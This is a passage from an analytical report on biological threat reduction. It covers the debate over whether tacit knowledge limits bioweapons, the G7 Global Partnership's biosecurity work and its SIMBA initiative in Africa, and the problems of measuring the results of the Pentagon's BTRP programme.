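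If the barrier is falling, there will soon be too many capable people for any programme to engage individually. Governments would then have to rely more on controlling pathogen collections, the sale of genetic material, and perhaps the publication of some research. The bird flu dispute shows how much decisions about publication depend on estimates of other people's skill. The American advisory board reversed its advice against publication after flu researchers revealed further details of the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting. A board may suppress useful science if it overestimates how easily others can repeat a result, or help an attacker if it underestimates this.

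Deskilling would make guarding pathogens more important, because it would remove another obstacle to making weapons, but inventories would still have the same weaknesses. The two views therefore support partly overlapping programmes and differ mainly over where additional money should go. BTRP's emphasis on laboratories over joint research fitted the materials view better.

### The dispute since 2020

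Official opinion reflects parts of both arguments. In 2015 the United States submitted a paper on tacit knowledge to a meeting of Biological Weapons Convention members, citing Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel. In 2018 a National Academies report on synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, concluded that the field "expands the range of actors" who could try to make new weapons. Novossiolova and colleagues, who quote the report, treat the spread of such knowledge as a problem that disarmament treaties alone can hardly solve.

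AI has renewed the argument. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of the podcast interview, Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve. This is a reasonable inference from earlier technologies, but she was discussing AI systems from early 2024 or before, and AI has improved a great deal since. Researchers have begun trials of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which test her claim more directly than historical evidence does.

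The historical record is unlikely to settle the dispute. By Ouagrham-Gormley's count, only two countries ever succeeded, both with tools now decades out of date, and most of what analysts know about the Soviet programme emerged after 1989. Lynn Eden, who introduced the H-Diplo reviews, proposed more useful questions about the gene-editing method CRISPR: which skills it still requires, which it makes unnecessary, and how often users make mistakes.

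Researchers could test how much know-how limits biological weapons by having people with different levels of training attempt the same harmless laboratory tasks, and repeating the exercise every few years. The results would be more informative than another collection of expert opinions. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better instructions and equipment should help novices only a little, while an experienced colleague at the bench should help them a lot. If the barrier is falling, the gap between novices and trained biologists should narrow from one round to the next.

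Such trials would still miss much of what Ouagrham-Gormley describes, since no short exercise can reproduce years of secret teamwork under a suspicious leader. Vogel recommends detailed case studies, including studies of failed projects, which researchers too often overlook. In an earlier paper, *Bioweapons proliferation*, she wrote that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were insufficient to assess the threat or design specific policies. To make them sufficient, researchers would need to identify which skills an attack of a given size requires and how many people have them. Governments have good reasons not to publish a precise account of those skills, so outsiders may never be able to check it fully.

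## The Global Partnership's turn to biological security (2011–2026)

The Global Partnership's original ten-year mandate ran to 2012. At their 2011 summit in Deauville, France, the G8 leaders agreed on four priorities for the years after that. Japan, Canada and Germany's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction* (2023), a working paper for members of the BWC, lists them as nuclear security, biological security, engagement with scientists, and help with UN Security Council Resolution 1540. That resolution obliges governments to take domestic measures against terrorists who seek weapons of mass destruction. The Partnership's members have since renewed the mandate with no end date.

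The list included neither submarines nor chemical weapons, the two programmes Russia had considered most important. The new priorities also had no natural end, unlike submarine dismantlement.

The United States chaired the Partnership in 2012. According to the US State Department, American officials planned to coordinate projects in the four areas and recruit more members. Britain took over the chair in 2013. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's report on that year, *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013), describes the Partnership as a delivery mechanism for like-minded states.

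### Thirty-one members, without Russia

By 2022 the Partnership's members were 30 countries and the European Union. Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had all received threat reduction aid, had joined their donors as members. Chile, Jordan, Mexico and the Philippines had also joined. No African country was a member, although Africa had become the focus of the Partnership's main joint project in biology.

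Davenport (2022), in *Global Partnership States Commit to Biosecurity Actions*, notes that Russia took part in the Partnership until the other leaders expelled it from the G8, which happened in 2014. The Partnership lost its main recipient, which had also been a donor. The expulsion had little direct effect on biological projects, because the Pentagon had already ended most of its biological work in Russia. It also does not explain the turn to biology, which the members, including Russia, had agreed in 2011.

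### How it works without a treaty or a common fund

The Partnership still has no underlying treaty or common fund. Each year, the country holding the G7 presidency chairs the Partnership and convenes its working group twice. About 140 people attended the meeting in Tokyo in March 2023. Smaller expert groups deal with biological security, chemical security, and nuclear and radiological security, and another covers issues common to all of them.

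In broad terms, members share information about threats and agree on areas to work in. Organisations that could carry out a project then present it at a meeting or through a members-only web portal, and a member that likes the idea pays for it. At the Vancouver meeting in November 2025, for example, staff of CRDF Global (2025), an American nonprofit, told the nuclear group about their work with Canada's foreign ministry. According to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*, a yearly Programming Annex details what members have supported.

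No one can require Global Partnership members to fund projects. The partnership's *Principles & Guidelines* make projects depend on each member's own priorities, so even an urgent request may go unanswered if it interests no donor. Annual changes of chair also make long projects hard to sustain. In 2025 Canada set up a small Coordination Unit to support whichever country holds the chair.

Members updated the Kananaskis principles and guidelines in the same year. Projects still need milestones, audits, donor access and protection against legal claims. The 2002 request to minimise pathogen holdings now reads "minimize and secure" and omits the claim that smaller stocks are less likely to reach terrorists. A new seventh principle covers disinformation and emerging technologies such as AI.

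### The five biological deliverables

The Partnership has five shared aims in biology, which it calls "deliverables". Members first agreed on them in 2010, reviewed them in 2018 and revised them in November 2025. The table slightly shortens the wording of the summary in the Global Partnership's *Biological Security*.

| Deliverable | Does it name a checkable result? |
|---|---|
| Secure and account for materials that pose a biological proliferation risk | Partly. Visitors can inspect locks and inventories, but the aim sets no number of sites. |
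| Develop and maintain effective measures to anticipate, prevent, prepare for, detect, investigate and disrupt deliberate misuse | No. Officials can count plans and laws, but the wording does not define "effective". |
| Strengthen the ability to identify, confirm, attribute and respond to biological attacks rapidly | Not as worded. An exercise could test speed if members agreed how fast is fast enough. |
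| Reinforce the BWC and other disarmament, non-proliferation and counter-terrorism obligations | Partly. Anyone can count treaty members and national laws, but "reinforce" has no threshold. |
| Reduce proliferation risks by promoting safe and responsible conduct in biological science | No. Organisers can count courses, but nobody can observe the reduction in risk directly. |

Canada, Britain, Italy and the United States support a United Nations project that pursues the fourth aim in Africa. Running from 2022 to 2026, it seeks to bring more countries into the BWC and helps governments write the necessary laws, submit the information reports that BWC members exchange, and appoint a national contact point. Donors can count how many countries take each of these steps, but a country can take all of them and still guard its laboratories badly.

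The 2025 revision added anticipating, investigating and attributing attacks, along with counter-terrorism obligations. An earlier version of the Global Partnership's *Biological Security* linked the deliverables to the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries contain outbreaks, but the current version does not. The language now focuses more on deliberate attacks, but the revision added no figures or dates to the summary. The guidelines require milestones for every project, so it is possible to see when a project has failed, but there is no similar way to tell whether the five shared aims have.

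### What the 311 projects show

The most complete figure for the members' biological work comes from a compilation that the Partnership gave to the BWC's Ninth Review Conference in late 2022. It covered 311 projects, in dozens of countries, that 20 members had funded or carried out since the previous review conference. The projects were worth more than $1.6 billion, an average of about $5 million each. Even allowing for different definitions of biological work, biology was no longer the minor part of the Partnership that it had been in 2004.

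Members compiled the list to show how they were meeting Article X of the BWC, which commits states to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A project qualified if it was relevant to that article, so support for ordinary disease control could count alongside a locked store for anthrax. Japan, Canada and Germany argue that such cooperation reduces biological threats whether they are natural, accidental or deliberate. That is plausible, but with such a broad definition the total cannot show how much money went towards keeping weapons from terrorists.

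The spending total also does not measure what any project delivered. It may understate members' spending, since it omits 11 of the 31, including Australia and South Korea. In February 2025 Termorshuizen (2025), speaking for Canada as chair in *Global Partnership Working Group*, put the members' programmes since 2002 at more than $26 billion across all kinds of weapons. She gave no breakdown by field, so the biological share of the $26 billion remains unknown.

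### The Africa initiative

The Partnership's main joint effort in biology is the Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA). Members and African officials discussed the idea in November 2020 at an online conference organised through Wilton Park, a British conference centre. The Global Partnership's *Background* argues that biological threats are too many and too varied for any one country to handle, and that donors succeeded in the first decade by working together on other problems. The comparison with that decade is loose, because several donors could help dismantle the same group of submarines, whereas SIMBA brings together many separate projects with different purposes.

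The Global Partnership's *Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)* lists four areas of work:

- biosafety and biosecurity in laboratories;
- national laws and institutions;
- disease surveillance;
- non-proliferation.

A coordination office at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, tracks the projects. The main African partner is the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency.

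Africa CDC already had a biosafety and biosecurity programme, launched with Canada and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Kebede and James, in *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*, date the launch to 2018. They report that at the time 81 per cent of African Union members had no biosecurity policy and almost none had oversight of dual-use research. Both men help to run SIMBA, so they are writing as insiders.

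Canada has paid for a large part of the work and announced a further $14 million in November 2023. The Global Partnership's *Ongoing Projects* lists Canada as a donor to six of nine projects running since 2025 and Britain to three, but it gives no amounts and is not presented as complete. Other donors include Portugal, Italy, Norway and Finland. Some of this work began before SIMBA. Finland started helping Tanzania's veterinary laboratories in 2014, and by 2024 five of them could run genetic tests for pathogens. Such results show what members have done in Africa, but not what SIMBA has added.

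The work depends heavily on outside money. *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats* (2025), a press release from the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), lists the World Bank, Canada and two American agencies among the supporters of Africa CDC's 2021–2025 plan. One of those agencies was the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs BTRP. The next plan is meant to help African governments pay more of the cost.

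The African Union has endorsed a model legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity, and by March 2025 12 of its members had adopted it. Adoption is one of SIMBA's clearer results because anyone can check it, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors visit laboratories or that a ministry has money to enforce the rules. Anne-Mari Venter, who chairs the programme's technical group for southern Africa, has argued that it is hard to sustain progress or attract long-term investment without legislation and accountability.

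Africa CDC runs accredited courses on managing biological risks and waste, maintaining safety cabinets and engineering containment laboratories. Kebede and James reported that it had trained and certified more than 200 people in March 2025. Ngailo (2026), in *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security*, gives more than 650 since 2022. Either training sped up a great deal or the two counts use different definitions. Canada also supports a degree in biosafety and biosecurity at Masinde Muliro University in Kenya, whose students spend time in working laboratories.

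Africa CDC has chosen regional centres to continue the teaching. The first was at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, which also manages permits for moving biological samples. The Global Partnership reports that in 2023 the institute handled 953 transfers, involving 41,182 samples, between South Africa and 62 other countries. These permits record only samples that someone moved openly.

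**Surveillance.** Much of the recent work resembles ordinary public health work. Canada and Britain fund a disease surveillance partnership that began in six countries in 2023 and later added Rwanda. The Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences* (2026), a set of project updates, reports that in May 2026 the surveillance partnership installed computers in Morocco and Tunisia and taught 13 people to analyse the genomes of viruses and bacteria. Military and security officials did not join the partnership's health officials for a dedicated discussion until April 2026. Participants agreed that in many countries the two sides still had no well-developed way of working together.

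Other projects deal more directly with deliberate attacks. In May 2026 the World Organisation for Animal Health helped Kenya hold a tabletop exercise, in which officials talked through their response to a deliberate release of bird flu. It exposed gaps in surveillance, diagnosis and emergency coordination. A month earlier the same organisation and INTERPOL had trained vets and police from nine countries to investigate suspicious outbreaks together. Exercises like Kenya's come closer to measuring a country's abilities than attendance figures do, especially if officials repeat them and compare the results.

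### How well has SIMBA worked?

Kebede and James offer two pieces of evidence that the training has made a difference. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda, organisers could quickly run courses on biosafety and sample transport because the curriculum and instructors already existed. Nigeria's score in an international evaluation of its health defences also rose by 20 per cent, but they take this figure from unpublished data. The Rwandan case is more useful because it shows people using what the programme had given them, but it concerns a natural outbreak, and there is no similar country without the programme to compare it with.

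In 2025 ASLM and Africa CDC reviewed the first five years of their programme and listed the working groups, the legal framework and a certification system for laboratories among its achievements. The following year Talkmore Maruta, ASLM's director of programmes, said that "success is not just about how many people we train" and that the real measure was whether countries could use their new abilities to prevent, detect and respond to threats. Both organisations have an interest in judging their own programme favourably, but Maruta's harder standard is the right one, and the published training totals do not show whether countries meet it.

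The Partnership's regional work extends beyond SIMBA. Canada announced $12.6 million in September 2023 to reduce biological and nuclear threats in Southeast Asia. The European Union has paid for biosafety and biosecurity courses in Latin America. A study for the Organization of American States found the terrorist threat there relatively low but still recommended better laboratory rules, partly because they also prevent accidents.

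### The German, Canadian and French chairs

Germany made biology the theme of its year as chair. In a declaration in Berlin in October 2022, the Partnership's members promised to "intensify our efforts" against biological threats and to expand the work in Africa. They asked BWC members to set up a group of experts and a regular system for reviewing new science, and they accused Russia of spreading disinformation about their projects. Davenport reports no sums or deadlines among the commitments. BWC members did set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, which could consider legally binding measures and was holding its second session by August 2023.

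Canada used its 2025 presidency mainly to improve how the Partnership works. Arms Control Today's *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (2025) reported that Canada wanted strategies for risks common to several kinds of weapon and more contact with countries outside the Partnership. By the end of the year, according to the Global Partnership (2025), members had adopted a plan for dealing with technologies that could help weapons programmes, including AI, gene editing and 3D printing, and had improved the portal that matches projects with donors. An independent evaluation affirmed the Partnership's "unique value" and recommended closer engagement and a higher public profile, but Canada's farewell message summarises these findings in one sentence and doesn't give the evidence for them.

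France took over in 2026, and a French official now co-chairs the biological group. Projects have continued, but the G7's own texts give less sign of high-level interest. The G7 leaders' endorsement on the Global Partnership's website dates from their June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy. The G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025), made up of the officials who handle the subject, still covered biological threats in its annual statement in August 2025. Its April 2026 statement was about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the *Statement of the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (NPDG)* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

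That is the only 2026 statement in the G7 Research Group's *G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Meetings*, a list kept at the University of Toronto. But the list omits the August 2025 statement, so the lack of a biological statement in 2026 proves little. When the G7 Foreign Ministers (2026) met in Paris in November, their declaration opened with long passages on Ukraine, Iran, Yemen, Lebanon and Gaza. Wars and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz were clearly taking up much of the ministers' attention, which makes it harder for a coordinating body with no money of its own to get noticed.

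The United States remains a member, but its visible part in the Africa initiative is small for a country that once promised half of the Partnership's money. It is a donor to one of the nine listed projects, the United Nations effort on the BWC, which is due to end in 2026. The list is incomplete and leaves out American work that does not carry the SIMBA label, so readers cannot judge from it how far the United States has cut its biological programmes. Membership does not oblige the United States to spend any set amount, but it does include a turn in the chair, and by the usual order of G7 presidencies the United States will set the Partnership's priorities in 2027.

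## Measuring results: from destroyed missiles to capability scores

The Global Partnership's members can list the biological projects they have funded, but they cannot say how far those projects have reduced the threat. The Pentagon had the same difficulty with its Biological Threat Reduction Program. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010, Congress told the secretary of defense to develop measures of the "impact and effectiveness" of Cooperative Threat Reduction and to have outside experts review them.

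### The Nunn–Lugar scorecard

The Pentagon already reported results on what it called the Nunn–Lugar scorecard, a running tally of what the programme had eliminated or secured, including intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and tonnes of chemical agent. In its reply to Congress, the Department of Defense (2010) defended the tally for weapons destruction because that work consists of separate events with clear end points.

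The tally had other advantages. Moscow had declared its missiles and chemical stocks under arms control treaties, so Congress could compare what had been eliminated with what remained. Scrapped submarines also could not return to service. Most importantly, the tally closely matched the result Congress wanted, which was fewer Soviet weapons.

Even here, officials had to choose the measure carefully. At Shchuch'ye in Russia, American engineers helped run a plant that destroyed shells filled with nerve agent. The Pentagon reported the tonnes of agent destroyed rather than what it spent on the engineers' advice, since it would have spent that money whether or not the advice fixed anything. By 3 August 2010 the plant had processed 532,806 munitions and destroyed about 1,462 tonnes of agent.

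Biological threat reduction had no equivalent of those tonnes, so the Pentagon counted buildings. According to Kharaishvili, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework*, the 2013 scorecard counted the facilities BTRP had built and equipped but did not fully reflect the programme's research partnerships or what staff in the new buildings could do.

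The Pentagon had recognized in 2010 that if Congress judged BTRP by how many regional diagnostic laboratories it had paid for, officials would have a reason to build more. Some countries might instead need training to make better use of the laboratories they had.

The National Academy of Sciences report *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) describes a case from Ukraine that shows how a count of buildings can mislead. The Pentagon had promised Ukraine a new central laboratory for dangerous human pathogens, then began to worry that the country could not afford to run it. American officials proposed upgrading an existing building instead, and Ukraine reluctantly agreed. The academy's committee thought this was a sensible correction that might give Ukraine a working laboratory sooner, although anyone tracking construction of the new building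 would have recorded no progress.

### The 2012 review

The Pentagon's 2010 report also proposed new measures for biology, which its staff had spent a year developing. Each had a minimum and a target. For pathogen collections, the target was no more than one collection per country. The minimum was no increase over the starting number, which a country could meet by changing nothing.

The National Academy of Sciences committee called the biological measures a solid starting point. Its main complaint was that there were 49 of them and the Pentagon had given all of them equal weight. The committee sorted them by what they recorded:

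- two concerned the partner country's budget;
- 20 concerned whether plans, rules and procedures existed;
- 23 concerned whether the country followed its procedures in an outbreak, so they recorded nothing if no outbreak occurred;
- four concerned results, such as the number of pathogen collections.

The committee thought that about 11 measures would be enough. It suggested using swing weighting to choose among them. A measure gets a high weight if it matters a great deal and the country still has far to go on it. Someone choosing a car may care most about safety, but if every car on the shortlist has the top safety rating, safety gets a weight of zero because it doesn't help with the choice.

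In its example for biology, the committee gave 100 points each to consolidating dangerous pathogens and securing them, 50 to a partner's budget for upkeep, and 10, 5 and 1 to three groups of written plans. The ten weights add up to 356, so the two measures of pathogen security make up 56 per cent of the total and the plans less than 5 per cent. The committee also gave 50 points to sending copies of strains to the United States, the practice that had caused delays and suspicion in partner countries. Weighting makes priorities explicit, but it does not ensure that they are good or that the partner shares them.

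The committee distinguished direct measures, which record progress towards the aim itself, from proxies, which record something related to it, as a cholesterol test does for the risk of heart disease. It also distinguished natural scales, which count or weigh something, such as missiles destroyed, from scales that evaluators construct, such as a five-star rating. It preferred a direct measure on a constructed scale to a proxy on a natural scale. For BTRP, a careful judgement of how well a country guards its pathogens would therefore be better than an exact count of people trained.

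The review recommended that the Pentagon measure what countries could do after working with BTRP that they could not do before. Partners would help set objectives and measures at the start of a project, and exercises and independent evaluators would test the results. The committee also noted that the Pentagon's measures compared partners' biosafety laws with American standards, so a country with safe laboratories could get a poor rating because it wrote its regulations differently.

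The committee warned that the Pentagon could "successfully accomplish what is easily measurable and still fail in the engagement". It also noted that the measures covered only Pentagon-funded projects, not the whole threat. BTRP could improve every partner's results while the most worrying pathogen collections remained in a country that refused to take part, as Russia largely had by then.

### From 73 candidates to one framework

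BTRP next hired the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to turn the advice into a system. In 2014, when the programme had about 20 partner countries, RAND's *Measuring Cooperative Biological Engagement Program (CBEP) Performance* drew on staff interviews to identify 73 possible measures. RAND rated each one for validity, feasibility, usefulness, reliability and relevance, and thought BTRP could adopt some of its recommended indicators immediately and others later.

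BTRP then presented the candidate measures to groups of doctors, vets, epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and biosecurity specialists. The groups kept measures that fitted the programme's mission and relied on data that staff could realistically obtain. After a trial in two countries in 2014 and assessments in 21 countries, BTRP introduced the finished framework in 2016. It has reviewed scores every year since 2017.

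One pillar of the framework covers biosafety and biosecurity, and the other covers biosurveillance. BTRP divides these into seven lines of effort, which contain 24 metrics and 170 more detailed indicators. Assessors score human and animal health separately.

| Pillar | Line of effort | Example of what assessors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety and biosecurity | Consolidating and securing pathogens | The country has an up-to-date inventory |
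| Biosafety and biosecurity | Managing risk inside laboratories | Staff use protective equipment properly |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | National rules | Regulations or guidelines exist |
| Biosurveillance | Disease detection | Clinicians have had training in recognising dangerous diseases |
| Biosurveillance | Laboratory diagnostics | Laboratories have the equipment they need |
| Biosurveillance | Analysing and investigating outbreaks | Data arrive from all parts of the country |
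| Biosurveillance | Reporting | Every district sends reports to the national level |

Assessors use a scale of 1 to 5:

1. Limited capacity: the country has basic buildings, equipment or documents.
2. Developed capacity: it has all the main equipment, procedures and training materials.
3. Demonstrated capability: trained staff use them consistently.
4. Sustained capability: the country has plans and processes that keep the work going.
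5. Regional leadership: it shares its expertise with other countries.

Each metric, line of effort and pillar has four scores. The start score describes conditions in a country before BTRP began work there, and the current score comes from the latest review. The threshold score is the target BTRP considers realistic with its existing plans and funding. The objective score is what the country could technically reach in five years if funding, law and politics were not obstacles.

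### An invented country

Suppose BTRP begins work in Velmaria, an invented country. Six regional stations keep anthrax and plague strains in their own freezers, and the health ministry has no reliable list of the strains. Velmaria's start score is 1 on the line of effort for consolidating and securing pathogens. BTRP has an agreement with the health ministry and money for one central store, so it sets a threshold of 3. It sets the objective at 4 because Velmaria has enough good microbiologists to run a single secure collection if the other obstacles disappeared.

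In the first year, the ministry documents what each station holds and agrees in principle to bring the strains together, which is enough for a score of 2. In the second year, two stations hand over their strains and the central store keeps accurate records, raising the score to 3. BTRP has met its threshold even though four stations still have their own freezers, because a 3 requires only progress towards consolidation.

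The agriculture ministry has listed its strains but refuses to move them, so Velmaria's animal health score remains at 2. A manager comparing the two scores would see that the next negotiations should be with the agriculture ministry. If the health ministry later stopped updating its inventory, the human health score would fall. Kharaishvili and colleagues consider it a strength of the framework that scores can fall, since earlier tallies of equipment and buildings could only go up.

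Inventories cannot detect secret copies, so Velmaria could also earn its 3 in the same year that a technician kept a private culture of anthrax. The score would still be correct, because it measures how the ministry manages its collection.

Combining scores can hide weaknesses. The published account does not give the formula for turning metrics into pillar scores. If BTRP used a simple average, a country that scored 3 for securing pathogens, 3 for laboratory practice and 1 for national rules would receive 2.3 for the pillar, and readers could not tell from that score that the country had no law on the subject. Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4, which nobody has shown.

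The top score has a different weakness, because a country earns a 5 for consolidation by promoting it to its neighbours and supporting shared reference laboratories. This may be valuable to the region, but a country with a 4 that does neither could guard its own strains just as well. On the general scale, a 1 means basic capacity, but for consolidation a country gets a 1 if it has not considered consolidating and has no credible records. Two assessors could reasonably score such a country differently if one thought it did not yet qualify for a 1.

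### Why BTRP does not count investigated outbreaks

One rejected measure would have recorded how many suspected outbreaks of priority diseases a country had in the past 12 months and what percentage it investigated. BTRP turned it down because the data would be hard to collect or inaccurate, and because the measure might penalise countries with fewer outbreaks.

Small numbers illustrate the second reason. A country that fails to investigate one of two suspected outbreaks scores 50 per cent, while a country that leaves four of 40 uninvestigated scores 90 per cent. The first country's score could rise to 100 per cent the following year by luck. A health ministry could also improve its percentage by recording fewer suspicions, which is the opposite of what BTRP wants.

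BTRP instead asks whether the country has documented an investigation in a written report or tested its investigators in an exercise. Both are easier to check, but a country can meet this standard with one good investigation and neglect the others. Rejecting the percentage makes sense for comparing countries in a single year, but less sense for following one country over a decade, when the numbers would be larger. By dropping it, BTRP gave up a possible measure of how often its partners' systems worked in ordinary use.

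### Do higher scores mean less danger?

A rising score is reasonable evidence that a country can do more than before, which makes scores a better measure than the number of laboratories. But BTRP's purpose is to prevent thefts and attacks, and these are too rare for a before-and-after comparison.

Suppose thieves would steal a dangerous strain somewhere in the partner countries once every ten years on average without the programme, and once every 20 years with it. If thefts occur independently, the chance of a decade with none is about 37 per cent without the programme and 61 per cent with it. A decade without a theft would therefore be weak evidence that BTRP had worked, even though in this example it had halved the rate of theft. These figures also assume that someone notices every theft.

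The Pentagon's border security programme had a similar problem. Guards know how many smugglers they catch but not how many they miss. Arrests could rise because of more smuggling or better policing, and they may fall because better guarding deters some smugglers. Since smugglers rarely carry nuclear material, officials looked at other contraband as a proxy. The National Academy of Sciences committee said there could be a strong case for counting Ukraine's seizure of smuggled frozen chicken legs as a threat reduction success, but that the Pentagon had to explain the connection.

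Exercises come closer to the real event, and the Pentagon used large ones to test the disease surveillance systems it had paid for in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Local staff had to recognise a disease in people and animals in the field, take samples, send them to the right laboratory, diagnose and report the disease, and destroy or safely store the microbe.

But preparing for the test took about a year, and the American agencies and contractors that had trained local staff also worked to get them through it. Passing showed that a country could perform well after intensive coaching, but not how a district vet would respond on an ordinary day. For one country, the Pentagon's 2010 measures and the exercise also gave different assessments, though the two sets of measures seemed much the same. The committee did not say which was right, but the disagreement is a reason to doubt that either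 was precise.

Constructed scales have also drawn criticism outside threat reduction. From 2004 the US Border Patrol asked local officials to rate each stretch of border on a five-level scale. These ratings put 873 miles of the south-western border under "operational control" and 1,120 miles not under control. The committee thought the scale somewhat subjective and objected that it mixed the resources at a site with the likelihood of catching someone there. The patrol's chief told Congress that he was replacing it. BTRP's scale is similarly mixed, since its lower levels describe equipment and documents and its higher levels describe what people do with them.

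Outsiders cannot easily check how serious these problems are, because BTRP does not publish the annual scores. The main account of the framework comes from people close to the programme. Two of its four authors worked for the contractors Jacobs and Booz Allen Hamilton, one was a division chief at BTRP, and the fourth worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency. They write that most partner countries are making the progress BTRP expected, but they give no scores. They also describe the framework as reliable and repeatable, without giving figures on how often two assessors agree. BTRP sets the threshold itself, so reaching it means the programme's own forecast was about right.

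There are good reasons for keeping scores private. Publishing a score of 1 for pathogen security would show thieves where security is weak, and partner governments might refuse visits that could embarrass them. BTRP could still give the scores to independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement, or publish averages without country names. Third parties carry out some of the assessments inside partner countries, and the programme does others as desk reviews, but the published account does not include the share of each.

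### Two public scores and COVID-19

Researchers have been able to test two similar scoring systems because their results are public. The first is the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization introduced in 2016. National officials and foreign experts score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies, also on a scale of 1 to 5. BTRP says its framework contributes to these evaluations. The second is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published in October 2019. It ranks 195 countries, mostly using published information, and put the United States first.

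COVID-19 tested the scores a few months later, and the United States went on to report more deaths than any other country. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared both scores with countries' early results and found no correlation with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a larger study published in *The Lancet* in 2022, examined 177 countries and found that neither score had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. It also found that greater trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates.

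Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to countries with high scores, because these countries tend to have older populations, which are more vulnerable to COVID-19, and to count their dead more completely. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the result, but their objection to raw death counts is sound.

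The question is probably still open, because the *Lancet* study also used estimates of total infections instead of reported cases. The findings depend on which outcome researchers choose and what they adjust for. At most, the evidence suggests that preparedness scores may have some relation to deaths in a pandemic, and that they leave out a great deal about how governments and citizens behave, such as whether a president listens to the country's laboratories.

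BTRP's scores would be even harder to test in this way. COVID-19 reached nearly every country and killed millions of people, so researchers had plenty of data, and they still disagreed. Thefts of pathogens provide almost no data. The pandemic also tested only surveillance and response, not whether countries that score well on securing anthrax are less likely to lose it.

### The return on relationships

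Defenders of BTRP also value the contact it creates between scientists, and some call the benefits the "return on relationships". Kharaishvili and colleagues concede that the framework does not yet measure this return consistently.

In a 2016 paper, *Scientific collaborations*, Fair and colleagues took up the question of how to measure results. Ambrosiano and colleagues (2020) proposed mapping research communities as networks to understand threat reduction. Such a map can show that a Georgian virologist works with more foreign colleagues than before, but not whether she would call one of them if a vial went missing.

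The National Academy of Sciences committee suggested that evaluators ask whether a scientist had contacted foreign colleagues when a dangerous infection or an anomaly appeared, and whether a laboratory was comfortable having visitors. The committee thought surveys like Ball and Gerber's of Russian scientists might also help, but warned that people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse.

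For now the evidence consists mostly of examples. The National Academies describe a US Navy medical laboratory in Egypt that was studying infectious diseases long before Cooperative Threat Reduction existed. The Egyptian government let its staff stay through the 1967 war with Israel and the seven-year break in diplomatic relations with the United States that followed, while it expelled similar foreign organisations. The case shows that a scientific relationship can survive a political rupture, but the National Academies chose it as an example of success, and the expelled organisations may also have had friendly local colleagues.

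BTRP had supported a ward for Lassa fever, a viral disease, in Kenema, Sierra Leone. When Ebola arrived in 2014, the diagnostic equipment was already there, and staff mainly needed new primers, the short pieces of DNA that direct a genetic test to a particular virus. In Uganda, BTRP had equipped two national institutions and 15 district laboratories before an outbreak of Marburg disease in 2017. The National Academies credit this work with reducing the outbreak's impact.

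Both claims are plausible, and the Sierra Leone account is fairly specific about what the earlier work saved. But nearly 12,000 people died of Ebola across West Africa, and the National Academies do not estimate how many more would have died without the equipment. They also do not compare the Uganda outbreak with one in a place BTRP had not reached.

The 2012 committee thought controlled trials unsuitable because the Pentagon had too few projects and conditions changed too often. These objections hold for whole countries but less so for districts. If BTRP equips 15 district laboratories this year and another 15 in three years, evaluators can compare how long each group takes to confirm a suspicious case in the meantime. They would learn how much the equipment speeds up diagnosis, including of common diseases, but not how much it deters an attacker.

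Evaluators could also compare results with costs. The 2012 review found no measure that did this for the biological programme, and the framework's published account does not include one. By 2020 BTRP's budget had been shrinking for several years, so its managers had to choose between partners. They could see which country's score had risen by a point, but they would also need to know how much the improvement had cost and whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere.

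### What has been measured

The table compares the main tools of biological threat reduction by the strength of the public evidence for each. "Partly measured" means some evidence exists but is incomplete, disputed or unpublished.

| Tool | Output: what the programme delivers | Outcome: what changes in the partner country | Impact: how much the threat falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling plants and destroying agent | Measured: buildings demolished, tonnes destroyed | Measured: the site can no longer produce weapons | Partly measured: the weapons capacity is gone, but former staff keep their skills |
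| Consolidating pathogen collections | Measured: strains moved, number of collections | Partly measured: audits can confirm an inventory but cannot find copies | Unmeasured |
| Upgrading laboratories | Measured: buildings, equipment, cost | Partly measured: certification, exercises and unpublished BTRP scores | Unmeasured, apart from one reported case of a thwarted theft |
| Training | Measured: courses and attendance, though totals conflict | Partly measured: exercises, and a few cases of trained staff responding to outbreaks | Unmeasured |
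| Engaging scientists | Partly measured: people paid, but often without proof of weapons experience | Partly measured: one survey of what Russian scientists said they would do | Unmeasured |
| Promoting norms and laws | Measured: treaty members, laws and codes adopted | Partly measured: BTRP scores enforcement but does not publish the results | Unmeasured |

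## Accusations against the laboratories and the change in US policy (2018–2026)

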